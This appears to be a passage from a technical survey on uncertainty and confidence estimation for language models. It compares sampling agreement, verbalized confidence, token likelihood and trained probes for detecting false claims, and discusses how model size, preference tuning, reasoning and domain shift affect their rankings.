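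Switching between the original and bare prompts changed the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145 under the bare prompt. The winning signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only statistically clear reversals. Token probabilities ranked the answers better under the original prompt than under the bare one.

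Most of the change came from the instructions, and the position of the answer in the text mattered less. The instructions probably matter because they change which form of answer the model is likely to write. If the model is likely to write a full sentence, even a correct one-word answer has a low probability. The results for multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to write a letter, fit this explanation. On those questions, the AUROC gap changed by 0.043 on average, and the same signal was always better.

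Changing how token probabilities were combined into one score also moved the gap, by 0.070 under the bare prompt and 0.026 under the original one. When Kim and Kang varied both the prompt and the combining method, the largest and smallest gaps for the same answers differed by 0.230 on average.

Verbalized confidence depends on how the answer is written. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang had the models rate correct answers, written either in the dataset's standard form or as the first alternative name on its list. Confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the standard form.

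Another comparison paired the standard correct answer with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received higher confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC within a question is 0.55, which is close to guessing. When a model's own answer was wrong, that answer received about as much confidence as the correct one.

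Kim and Kang did not test long answers, but the same problems could arise there. Claim probability and CCP normally use the text that produced the claim, which is the context Kim and Kang recommend when a model scores its own answer. Self-assessment usually applies to a claim that a splitter has reworded, so a different splitter could change the stated confidence even if it extracted the same facts.

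### Drawing the accuracy–rejection curve

The way results are plotted can also change a ranking, even when the scores stay the same. Agreement fell from first to last among five confidence methods when Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the straight lines in their accuracy–rejection curves with steps. The steps hold accuracy constant until the next available threshold. The table shows the area under each kind of curve, averaged over four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B.

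| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Token probability has almost no ties, so its area stays the same.

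The effect is easiest to see with a signal that gives every item the same score. If 60% of the classifications are correct, the user can keep all of them, with an accuracy of 0.6, or reject all of them, where accuracy is set to 1 by convention. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area of 0.8, even though the signal contains no information, while joining them with steps gives 0.6.

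In the study, random scores had an area of 0.652 when the curve was drawn with steps, which should be close to the average accuracy. With straight lines, a constant score would therefore have an area of about 0.83, more than any of the five methods, so Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend steps.

This finding concerns classification, and agreement was based on only four samples. The finding does not affect the AUROCs in the earlier sections, because a constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5. But the prediction rejection ratio uses the same kind of curve, so straight lines could also inflate that metric for yes-or-no agreement or verbalized confidence on claims.

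### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

At a minimum, a comparison of signals should keep these conditions the same:

- Every signal scores the same claims from the same answers, with the same truth labels. If a signal cannot score a claim, the claim stays in the test and counts as a tie.
- Every signal can draw on the same labelled examples, whether for training, for choosing a version or for setting a threshold. The test claims come from answers on other subjects.
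- One model splits the answers for all signals. If another model judges agreement, its own opinion of each claim serves as an additional baseline.
- Signals have the same computing budget, or the results show accuracy at several levels of cost.
- The prompts, the formula for combining token probabilities and the treatment of ties stay fixed across models and test sets.

The results should include pooled AUROC, within-answer AUROC and the share of false claims. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole answers, because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. Kim and Kang's sensible rule for close contests is to name a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference between the two signals excludes zero.

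## Effects of model size, preference tuning and reasoning

A ranking of confidence signals measured on one language model may not hold for another. Models differ in their number of parameters, the training they get after they learn to predict text, and whether they reason before answering, and each difference affects some signals more than others.

### Agreement and self-assessment in larger models

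*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* provides the most direct evidence on model size. It compares two confidence signals, resampling agreement and ratings from 0 to 10, on seven models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Biographies: agreement | Biographies: rating | LongFact: agreement | LongFact: rating | WildHallucinations: agreement | WildHallucinations: rating |
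|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.812 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.819 | 0.650 | 0.801 | 0.679 | 0.813 | 0.681 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.798 | 0.708 | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.823 | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.713 | 0.817 | 0.772 |
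| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 | 0.716 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.792 |

In every model family and on every test set, agreement had a lower AUROC with the largest model than with the smallest, while ratings had a higher one. On LongFact, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.819 with Qwen2 7B to 0.766 with Qwen2 72B, while that of ratings rose from 0.626 to 0.771, slightly above agreement. The order also reversed with Llama 3, where agreement was 0.104 higher than ratings with the 8B model and 0.005 lower with the 70B model.

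A gap of 0.005 is effectively a tie. On WildHallucinations, ratings led slightly more clearly with the two largest models, by 0.015 and 0.029. On biographies, however, agreement still led by 0.118 with Qwen2 72B and by 0.093 with Llama 3 70B. When the two signals perform equally well, ratings are preferable because they don't require generating new answers.

Ratings also became better calibrated on biographies. Their ECE fell from 0.415 to 0.114 between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models, and from 0.268 to 0.106 with Llama 3, which is about the same as the ECE of agreement. On LongFact, the ECE of ratings rose slightly from 0.035, the value for both small models. *Atomic Calibration* suggests that self-assessment improves with size because larger models are better at judging statements.

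The test may exaggerate agreement's decline. Each model rated its own claims, so the rater became more capable as the models grew, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged agreement for all seven. A stronger judge might have kept agreement ahead of self-rating.

Label errors could also contribute, because they lower AUROC more when false claims are rare. Suppose a checker mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the share of true claims rises from 85% to 90%, a signal whose AUROC would be 0.85 with correct labels drops from a measured 0.77 to 0.74, even though the signal is no worse. The AUROC of agreement fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on LongFact. Label errors would also lower the AUROC of ratings, so ratings may have improved more than the measured gain.

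The size comparison leaves out P(True), although P(True) with context beat ratings on every test set for the three smallest models. With Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations, it also beat agreement, 0.835 to 0.820. Self-assessment might therefore match agreement at a smaller model size if researchers read the probability of "True" instead of asking the model for a number.

### Token likelihood and probes in larger models

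Token likelihood tends to separate true from false claims less well in larger models, while probes do slightly better. Obeso and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B. On LongFact answers, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.76 to 0.71 with the larger model, that of the linear probe rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and that of semantic entropy barely changed.

The contrast was sharper on TriviaQA's short questions. Entropy's score fell from 0.94 to 0.84, and the scores for perplexity and semantic entropy each fell by about 0.1. The linear probe's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95, so it went from slightly below entropy to 0.11 above it.

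These two models differ in more than size, because Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1 and Meta may have trained it differently. Likelihood also did not get worse everywhere. On mathematics problems, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.71 to 0.78, although that of entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

Han and colleagues tested probes over a wider range of sizes. On biographies written by each model, AUROC was 0.726 with 3 billion parameters, 0.736 with 8 billion, 0.745 with 70 billion and 0.758 with 405 billion. They describe this as steady improvement with the logarithm of model size. The reported margins of error are about 0.01, so the differences between neighbouring sizes are weak evidence of improvement. AUROC rose by 0.03 from the smallest model to the largest, which has 135 times as many parameters.

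Each of these probes also scored different text. About 34% of the claims were true in the 3B model's biographies, 54% in the 8B model's and 71% in the 70B model's. A larger model might give the probe better activations but also write claims that are harder to judge, and a single score per model can't separate the two effects.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder

A signal can score worse on a larger model even if it separates each kind of error from true claims as well as before. Suppose a small model makes 40 false claims. Thirty are guesses, which the signal always ranks below the true claims. The other ten are misconceptions that the model states with confidence, and their scores have the same distribution as those of true claims. The signal's AUROC is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

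A larger model has learned the facts behind 20 of those guesses but has the same ten misconceptions. Misconceptions now make up half of its 20 remaining errors, so AUROC falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Although the larger model is more accurate, a reader who relies on the signal will catch a smaller share of its errors.

One way to test this explanation is to keep the detector fixed and change the model that wrote the text, as Obeso and colleagues did with adapter probes on five models. All the probes did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones, which fits the explanation. But the difficulty may lie in the true claims. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller detector has never learned and so can't recognise as correct.

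They also found that probes built on larger models did better, whichever model wrote the text. But the adapters in a larger model have more weights to train, which could explain some of the improvement.

Han and colleagues' results are less consistent. The table shows AUROC for each pair of reading model (rows) and writing model (columns).

| Probe on | Claims by 3B | Claims by 8B | Claims by 70B | Claims by 405B | Claims by GPT-4o-mini |
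|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | – | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B | – | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Llama 405B | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The 3B probe did worse on claims by larger models. But the 8B and 70B probes did better on claims by the 405B model than on claims by their own model, and slightly better on those 405B claims than the 405B probe did. The larger probes clearly outperformed the smaller ones on claims by GPT-4o-mini. The test used only 30 biographies, so chance may explain some of these irregularities.

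Agreement signals also performed differently on related commercial models in tests by Bouchard and colleagues. On biographies, the best agreement signal had an AUROC of 0.80 with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.76 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, the more capable model. The share of correct claims was almost the same, at 72% and 73%, so the rarity of false claims can't explain the gap, but errors that are harder to detect could. On the study's science and geography questions, the AUROC was 0.67 with both models.

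Harder errors probably account for some of the decline in agreement and token likelihood, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation because ratings and probes did not decline as well. Agreement and token likelihood depend on the model giving some probability to alternatives as it writes, and a larger model may do this less for the errors it still makes. A rating comes from reassessing the claim after it is written, and a probe is trained on labelled errors, so both could catch some errors to which the model gave high probability.

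### How preference tuning can detach probability from truth

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. If 60% of comparable texts say that a painter was born in Bergen and 40% say Oslo, a good base model gives the two cities probabilities close to 0.6 and 0.4. Developers usually then train the model on example conversations (instruction tuning) and on judgements of which of two answers is better (preference tuning).

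In a common form of preference tuning, the model maximises a reward $r$, which stands for how much people like an answer, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the best probabilities for answer $y$ are

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

A weaker penalty lets the reward change a claim's odds more. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and each claim has a single rival. If a claim's reward is 1 point higher than its rival's, tuning multiplies the claim's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. The table shows the effect on three claims.

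| Claim | Probability before tuning | Reward advantage | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.988 |
| C | 0.60 | 2 | 0.9998 |

Claims A and B show the first effect, sharpening. Both probabilities move close to 1, which makes calibration much worse if only 60% of claims like B are true. AUROC doesn't change, because A still ranks above B. Claim C shows the second effect, overtaking A because people liked it more. This lowers AUROC if their reasons had nothing to do with truth, but it can raise AUROC if people tend to prefer true answers.

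A collapse in token probabilities is therefore clear evidence of poor calibration and much weaker evidence of poor ranking.

### Base and tuned models compared

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of open models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and arithmetic and recorded the probability of the answer's letter. The tuned models had gone through several stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

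In most model families, instruction tuning made calibration worse. Many tuned models put nearly all of the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was correct. Mistral's models were an exception. Müller and colleagues call this concentration of probability polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, in which scores are too high but still vary with the chance of being right.

Müller and colleagues argue that a polarized model has lost the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that recalibration can't restore it. A calibration plot can't establish this. If every right answer scored 0.9999 and every wrong one 0.99, they would all land in the same bin even though the scores ranked them perfectly. The paper also reports AUROC, which measures ranking, but doesn't use it to judge the signals.

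Results on claims also suggest that tuned models' probabilities retain some information about which claims are true. In *Atomic Calibration*, P(True) was badly calibrated on biographies, but it had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 across three tuned models and three test sets. Measuring how tuning affects the ranking of claims would require computing token probabilities for the same claims with the base and tuned versions of one model and comparing the AUROCs.

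In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues compared four signals on the same 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions. The responses came from 12 models, seven instruction-tuned and five trained to reason. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. For multiple-choice questions, the models argued for or against each option separately, which allowed free text but kept the truth labels simple.

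Only agreement, measured as how many of ten responses to a prompt reached the same conclusion, was well calibrated. Conclusions that recurred more often were more often correct. For many models, P(True) was close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the same polarization. Verbalized confidence took only a few values, most of them high.

CCP failed because it was multiplied over the whole response. Even if every token had a CCP of 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens would score 0.00004. A claim contains only a few words, so this result is weak evidence about how CCP performs on claims. Agreement between responses may also work less well on claims than it did here. A program can easily tell whether two responses give the same number or accept the same option, but deciding whether a biography supports a claim is harder and leads to more mistakes.

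How useful token probabilities are can also differ greatly between providers. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of all tokens in a biography and measured how well this average tracked the biography's share of correct claims. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship. For comparison, it also gives the correlations for plain entailment scores averaged over claims.

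| Model | Token likelihood | Plain entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.56 |

For the Gemini models, token likelihood did not help distinguish accurate biographies from inaccurate ones. Plain entailment worked at least as well on these biographies as on those by the GPT models, so they were not unusually hard to judge. The cause is unknown, but it could be preference tuning, another part of the training, or how the providers compute and report probabilities. These correlations compare whole biographies, so they don't show how well token likelihood would rank the claims within one.

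### Reasoning models

Some models write out reasoning before the final answer, either because the prompt asks for it (chain-of-thought prompting) or because their training rewards it. Their final answers are more often correct, but the token probabilities in those answers can become less informative.

The largest test of this uses SALT, the benchmark of long problems with exact answers that Amit and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its more than 50 models include GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. The six main tasks are:

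- multiplying two matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another;
- predicting the output of a Python function;
- finding all the truth values that follow from a set of logical formulas;
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement;
- listing every word of a given kind, such as colours, in the order in which a passage mentions them.

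There are 1,748 problems in total, with about 55,000 separate items. A program splits each answer into items, such as single matrix entries, and lines, such as matrix rows, and marks each item and line right or wrong.

Token likelihood did better than verbalized confidence on both ranking and calibration. The best signal for ranking was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which orders items the same way as claim probability. Several likelihood signals were nearly tied for calibration.

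All the signals ranked single items poorly. Besides the weak within-answer results, Amit and colleagues found that pooled AUROC was significantly lower for items than for lines. Bouchard and colleagues, by contrast, found a higher AUROC for claims than for sentences, the larger units.

SALT's strict marking may contribute to the difference. It compares items by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the later letters count as wrong even if each is the correct complement of the letter the model had reached. The model still assigns these letters high probabilities because they are correct apart from the shift. Amit and colleagues also tried realigning the sequences, which changed the results on some tasks, but they kept the strict marking because they considered it more realistic.

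Errors also tend to cluster. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors were the cause, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own DNA answers and had them regenerate a later letter. Corrupting correct letters lowered accuracy more than repairing wrong ones raised it. Reasoning models were no more resistant to earlier mistakes than other tuned models. A low-confidence item may therefore be a reason to doubt everything after it, even items with high probabilities.

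To measure the effect of reasoning, Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one instruction-tuned and one trained to reason. They also tested instruction-tuned models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.61. Prompting changed these measures in the same directions as training, but much less.

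In a statistical analysis, higher accuracy accounted for the reasoning models' gain in calibration, and reasoning had no significant effect beyond that. A model that gives high confidence to everything becomes better calibrated just by being right more often, so the gain doesn't mean that reasoning models are better at judging their own answers.

The ranking may be worse because the test computes confidence from only the tokens of the final answer and ignores the reasoning before them. Once a model has calculated a matrix entry as 135, it only has to copy the number into the answer, so 135 gets a high probability whether or not the calculation was correct. Any uncertainty would show up earlier, in the probabilities of the calculation's tokens.

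Fewer and harder errors could also explain part of the fall. Amit and colleagues ran a separate maze task on only some of the models, and those that found more of the correct path tended to have a lower AUROC.

The effect may depend on how a developer trains its reasoning models. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave its letter nearly all the probability. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models weighed several options at length. Their probabilities stayed more spread out, and they were about as well calibrated as base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference but could not test this, because the developers have not published the details.

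Reasoning may also help self-assessment. Verbalized confidence was slightly more informative for reasoning models than for other tuned models. The difference was clearest for gpt-oss on the hardest science questions.

SALT's tasks require careful computation and copying, not recall of facts, so its results may not apply to biographies. Amit and colleagues checked whether the signals ranked in the same order on two other tests. At the line level, the signals' AUROC rankings on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, had a correlation of 0.68. The SALT ranking only weakly matched the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that relies more on knowledge.

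The little evidence on factual claims agrees with SALT. In Liu and Wang's tests on biographies, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 with Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason by default, and 0.51 with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the two models also differ in size, developer and training. The Qwen3-4B result fits poorly with Müller and colleagues' finding that Qwen3's token probabilities remain informative, but they used a larger Qwen3 model and measured calibration on answer letters, while Liu and Wang measured the ranking of claims.

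## Effects of a change of domain

A confidence signal that works on biographies may work less well on chemistry or medicine. If the signal needs no training, the drop must come from the new test, for example because the model's repeated answers are a weaker guide to its errors there. A probe may also do worse because it learned patterns that hold only for its training data.

### Agreement and self-assessment on other subjects

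Bouchard and colleagues tested the same signals on biographies and on the science and geography questions of FactScore-STEM-Geo. The table gives the AUROC of each model's best agreement signal, with verbalized confidence for comparison.

| Model | Agreement, biographies | Agreement, science and geography | Verbalized, biographies | Verbalized, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
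| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Agreement stayed ahead with all five models, but its average lead over verbalized confidence halved, from 0.13 to 0.07.

Subject matter may not be the main cause. Bouchard and colleagues found little variation between the new set's four very different categories (nerves, mountains, chemical elements and scientific laws). All four contain only entries with very long Wikipedia articles, whereas the biographies cover people who vary widely in prominence, and this variation can raise pooled AUROC.

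Label errors may also be more common in the new set, because the checker has to search longer articles. If those errors were unrelated to the signals, they would shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. On average, that distance fell by about 31% for agreement and about 14% for verbalized confidence. Label errors alone therefore probably don't explain the drop in agreement's AUROC, although the 14% figure is imprecise because verbalized confidence started close to 0.5.

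The results in *Atomic Calibration* also depend on the test set. The table compares the AUROC of agreement with that of P(True) with context.

| Model | Biographies: agreement | Biographies: P(True) | LongFact: agreement | LongFact: P(True) | WildHallucinations: agreement | WildHallucinations: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.813 | 0.798 |
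| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 | 0.755 | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.812 |

Agreement beat P(True) in eight of the nine comparisons, but the two signals were within 0.015 of each other on WildHallucinations. P(True) scored 0.02 to 0.09 higher there than on biographies, while agreement scored almost the same on both. Part of P(True)'s gain may come from recognising unfamiliar subjects, since about half of the entities in WildHallucinations have no Wikipedia page.

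Context, which helped little on biographies, raised the AUROC of P(True) by 0.03 to 0.09 on LongFact and by 0.01 to 0.05 on WildHallucinations.

The ranking of the signals changes more between domains when researchers average the claim scores into one score per answer. With Mistral 7B, P(True) with context best predicted which biographies were more accurate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 against 0.75 for agreement. On LongFact, agreement did much better, with 0.64 against 0.48 for P(True) with context. Bouchard and colleagues similarly found that graph signals tracked the accuracy of whole biographies best but were rarely competitive on science and geography, where the highest correlation for each model fell to 0.37–0.62, from 0.60–0.74 on biographies.

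### Calibration and thresholds on a new subject

Calibration changes more between test sets than ranking does. In *Atomic Calibration*, the three small models' ratings from 0 to 10 had an expected calibration error of 0.27 to 0.45 on biographies but 0.04 to 0.10 on LongFact. For Llama and Qwen, ratings were better calibrated than agreement on both LongFact and WildHallucinations but ranked claims less well.

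The models were probably no better at rating their own claims on LongFact than on biographies. The Brier scores imply that roughly 85% of the LongFact claims were true, compared with fewer than half of the biography claims, so the same tendency to give high ratings causes little calibration error on LongFact. A low ECE on one subject is therefore weak evidence that the scores will be calibrated on another.

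A user who flags claims that score below a fixed threshold also needs that threshold to work on new subjects. Bouchard and colleagues tested this with about 18,000 claims by Llama 4 Maverick. For each signal and test set, they used half of the claims to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score for identifying true claims, then applied it to the other half. They repeated the test with the threshold chosen on the other test set.

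| Signal | Biographies: own threshold | Biographies: borrowed threshold | Science and geography: own threshold | Science and geography: borrowed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entailment | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Closeness | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Re-asking (non-contradiction) | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

Bouchard and colleagues conclude that thresholds carry over with minimal loss, but they measure that loss in F1, which is lenient when most claims are true. If a share $p$ of the claims is true, a user who keeps every claim gets an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is about 0.81 on these biographies and 0.85 on the science and geography questions.

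On science and geography, none of the thresholds beat keeping every claim, so the test can hardly show whether they transfer. On biographies, plain entailment gained about 0.03 with its own threshold and lost all of that gain with the threshold set on the other subject. Re-asking seems to transfer perfectly only because its thresholds reject almost no claims. A better test would set the threshold for a given false alarm rate on one subject, then measure the false alarms and the errors caught on the other.

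### Missing knowledge and several valid answers

A model can be uncertain for different reasons, and the mix of reasons varies between subjects and prompts. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated three of them by preparing three versions of 539 short questions:

- The single-answer version has one valid answer, so the model should be uncertain only if it lacks the knowledge.
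- The several-answer version accepts any one of a list, for example either of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
- The ambiguous version leaves out necessary information, such as which building or which tournaments the question is about.

GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them. Five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, answered them. A direct answer to an ambiguous question counted as wrong because the model should have asked what the user meant. The models almost never asked, so Goloburda and colleagues mixed ambiguous questions with single-answer ones to get both right and wrong responses. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio averaged over the models (higher is better).

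| Signal | Single answer | Several answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement (graph eigenvalues) | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density combines the probabilities of sampled answers with their similarity to the original answer. It did best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but not in any other setting.

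A model can look less certain than it is when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model knows four works by a painter equally well. When a user asks for one of them, each has a probability of 0.25, and a new answer repeats the first choice only a quarter of the time. A model guessing evenly among four possible birth years would produce the same numbers. Token likelihood and agreement between answers therefore can't show whether a model knows several right answers or is guessing at a single one.

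Ambiguity has the opposite effect and makes answers look reliable, because the model picks one interpretation without flagging the ambiguity and often repeats it. Verbalized confidence was the best signal on ambiguous questions for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which suggests that some models can detect an unclear question when they rate their answer to it.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Between questions with one valid answer and questions with several, the score for sequence probability hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (0.594 to 0.585) and Qwen-2.5-14B (0.539 to 0.550), but it fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.495 to 0.284 for GPT-4.1. A model's probability can split between valid answers only if the model has learned more than one, so models that have learned more facts may be affected more. But Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 also made few errors.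 GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the several-answer questions wrong, so its scores are noisy.

Goloburda and colleagues did not test long answers or probes, but a request for facts about a mountain is an extreme case of a question with several valid answers. If each answer has room for 25 facts and the model knows only 25, every new answer repeats all of them. If it knows 100 and picks at random, each true fact recurs in a quarter of the new answers on average, which may not be much more often than an invented one.

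This could explain part of agreement's decline in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, since subjects with very long Wikipedia articles give a model many facts to choose from. Biographies also follow a more fixed pattern of birth, education and career. If this explanation is right, an omission should be weaker evidence of an error in science and geography than in biographies. Plain entailment, which penalises omissions, still beat non-contradiction, which largely ignores them, but its average lead in AUROC fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Among the signals that start from claims, non-contradiction signals were the strongest for whole answers.

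The same explanation doesn't fit verbalized confidence. It declined most when questions had several valid answers in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, but it declined less than agreement in those by Bouchard and colleagues. The difference may come from what the model has to judge. Whether a mountain is 4,478 metres high doesn't depend on what else the answer could have mentioned, so a model's confidence in a complete claim should be less sensitive to the alternatives than its confidence in a reply to a "name one" question.

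How well a signal works also depends on the type of claim. Han and colleagues argue that the versions of semantic entropy and P(True) that first turn a claim into a question work adequately for simple definitions but poorly for complex statements, because it is hard to write a suitable question for them. These signals would be at a disadvantage in a subject with many such statements.

### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

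*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* provides the strongest evidence that probes can still work when the subject changes. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on answers to LongFact, LongFact++ and TriviaQA questions, then tested them on health questions from HealthBench and on mathematics problems. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B: LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B: health | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B: LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B: health | Llama-3.3-70B: mathematics |
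|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.780 |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.654 | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Adapter probe | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.875 |

The probes did as well on health questions as on LongFact, but the signals that need no training scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower. With Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's lead over the best of these signals grew from 0.09 to 0.19. At a 10% false alarm rate, this probe still detected 58% of the hallucinated entities, while perplexity detected 20%, down from 36% on LongFact.

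The health test is a smaller change of domain than it seems. The training data contained no HealthBench prompts, but it did include some biomedicine, since one LongFact++ topic was the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication. Claude Sonnet 4 also labelled both the training data and the health data, so a probe that had learned patterns specific to its labels would score higher on the health questions too.

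Mathematics is much further from the training data. Solutions have no names or dates to check, so Obeso and colleagues scored each one by its highest-scoring token and tested whether that score separated right solutions from wrong ones. Both probes did well, which they take as a sign that the probes detect a general property of correctness. However, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe with the smaller model.

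Solution length may also have helped the probes. A maximum over many tokens tends to be higher than a maximum over few, and harder problems usually need longer solutions that are more often wrong. Comparing the probes with a token count would show how much of their score comes from length.

Han and colleagues call their main scores of 0.73 to 0.76 "In-Domain", meaning that each probe judged text from the same model it was trained on. But the subject changed from LongFact topics in training to biographies in testing, so these scores already include the loss in performance from changing subject.

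Han and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, using a probe trained on biographies. The table gives the AUROC of both probes for Llama-3.1-8B. Where the training and test subjects match, the scores come from held-out claims.

| Training claims | Tested on LongFact | Tested on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Biographies | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Training a probe on the wrong subject lowers its score by about the same amount in both directions. Compared with a probe trained on the subject being tested, the score is 0.11 lower on biographies and 0.09 lower on LongFact. The researchers conclude that the probe trained on biographies generalises worse, because its score falls by 0.15 when it is tested on LongFact instead of biographies, while the LongFact probe's score falls by only 0.05 in the opposite case. But those drops also reflect how hard each test set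 is.

Even these drops may overstate the effect of changing domain. Overlap in people or topics between the training and held-out claims may inflate the 0.80 and the 0.86, since a probe trained on many false claims about a person can learn to rate other claims about that person as false. The checker for one set also relied on Wikipedia and the checker for the other on web search, so moving a probe between the sets changes the standard of truth as well as the subject.

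Other probes transferred less well. The probes that Mahaut and colleagues trained on single facts did much worse on another dataset, and Shelmanov and colleagues' large detectors overfitted when they took hidden states as input. Obeso and colleagues' probes may have transferred better because their training prompts were more varied, but nobody has tested this by varying only the number of topics in the training data.

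### From short answers to long ones

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, because a trivia question has one known answer and needs no web search. Obeso and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on TriviaQA could find errors in LongFact answers. Its AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of a probe trained on long answers. Adding more short examples improved it, but it still scored lower at every training set size they tried.

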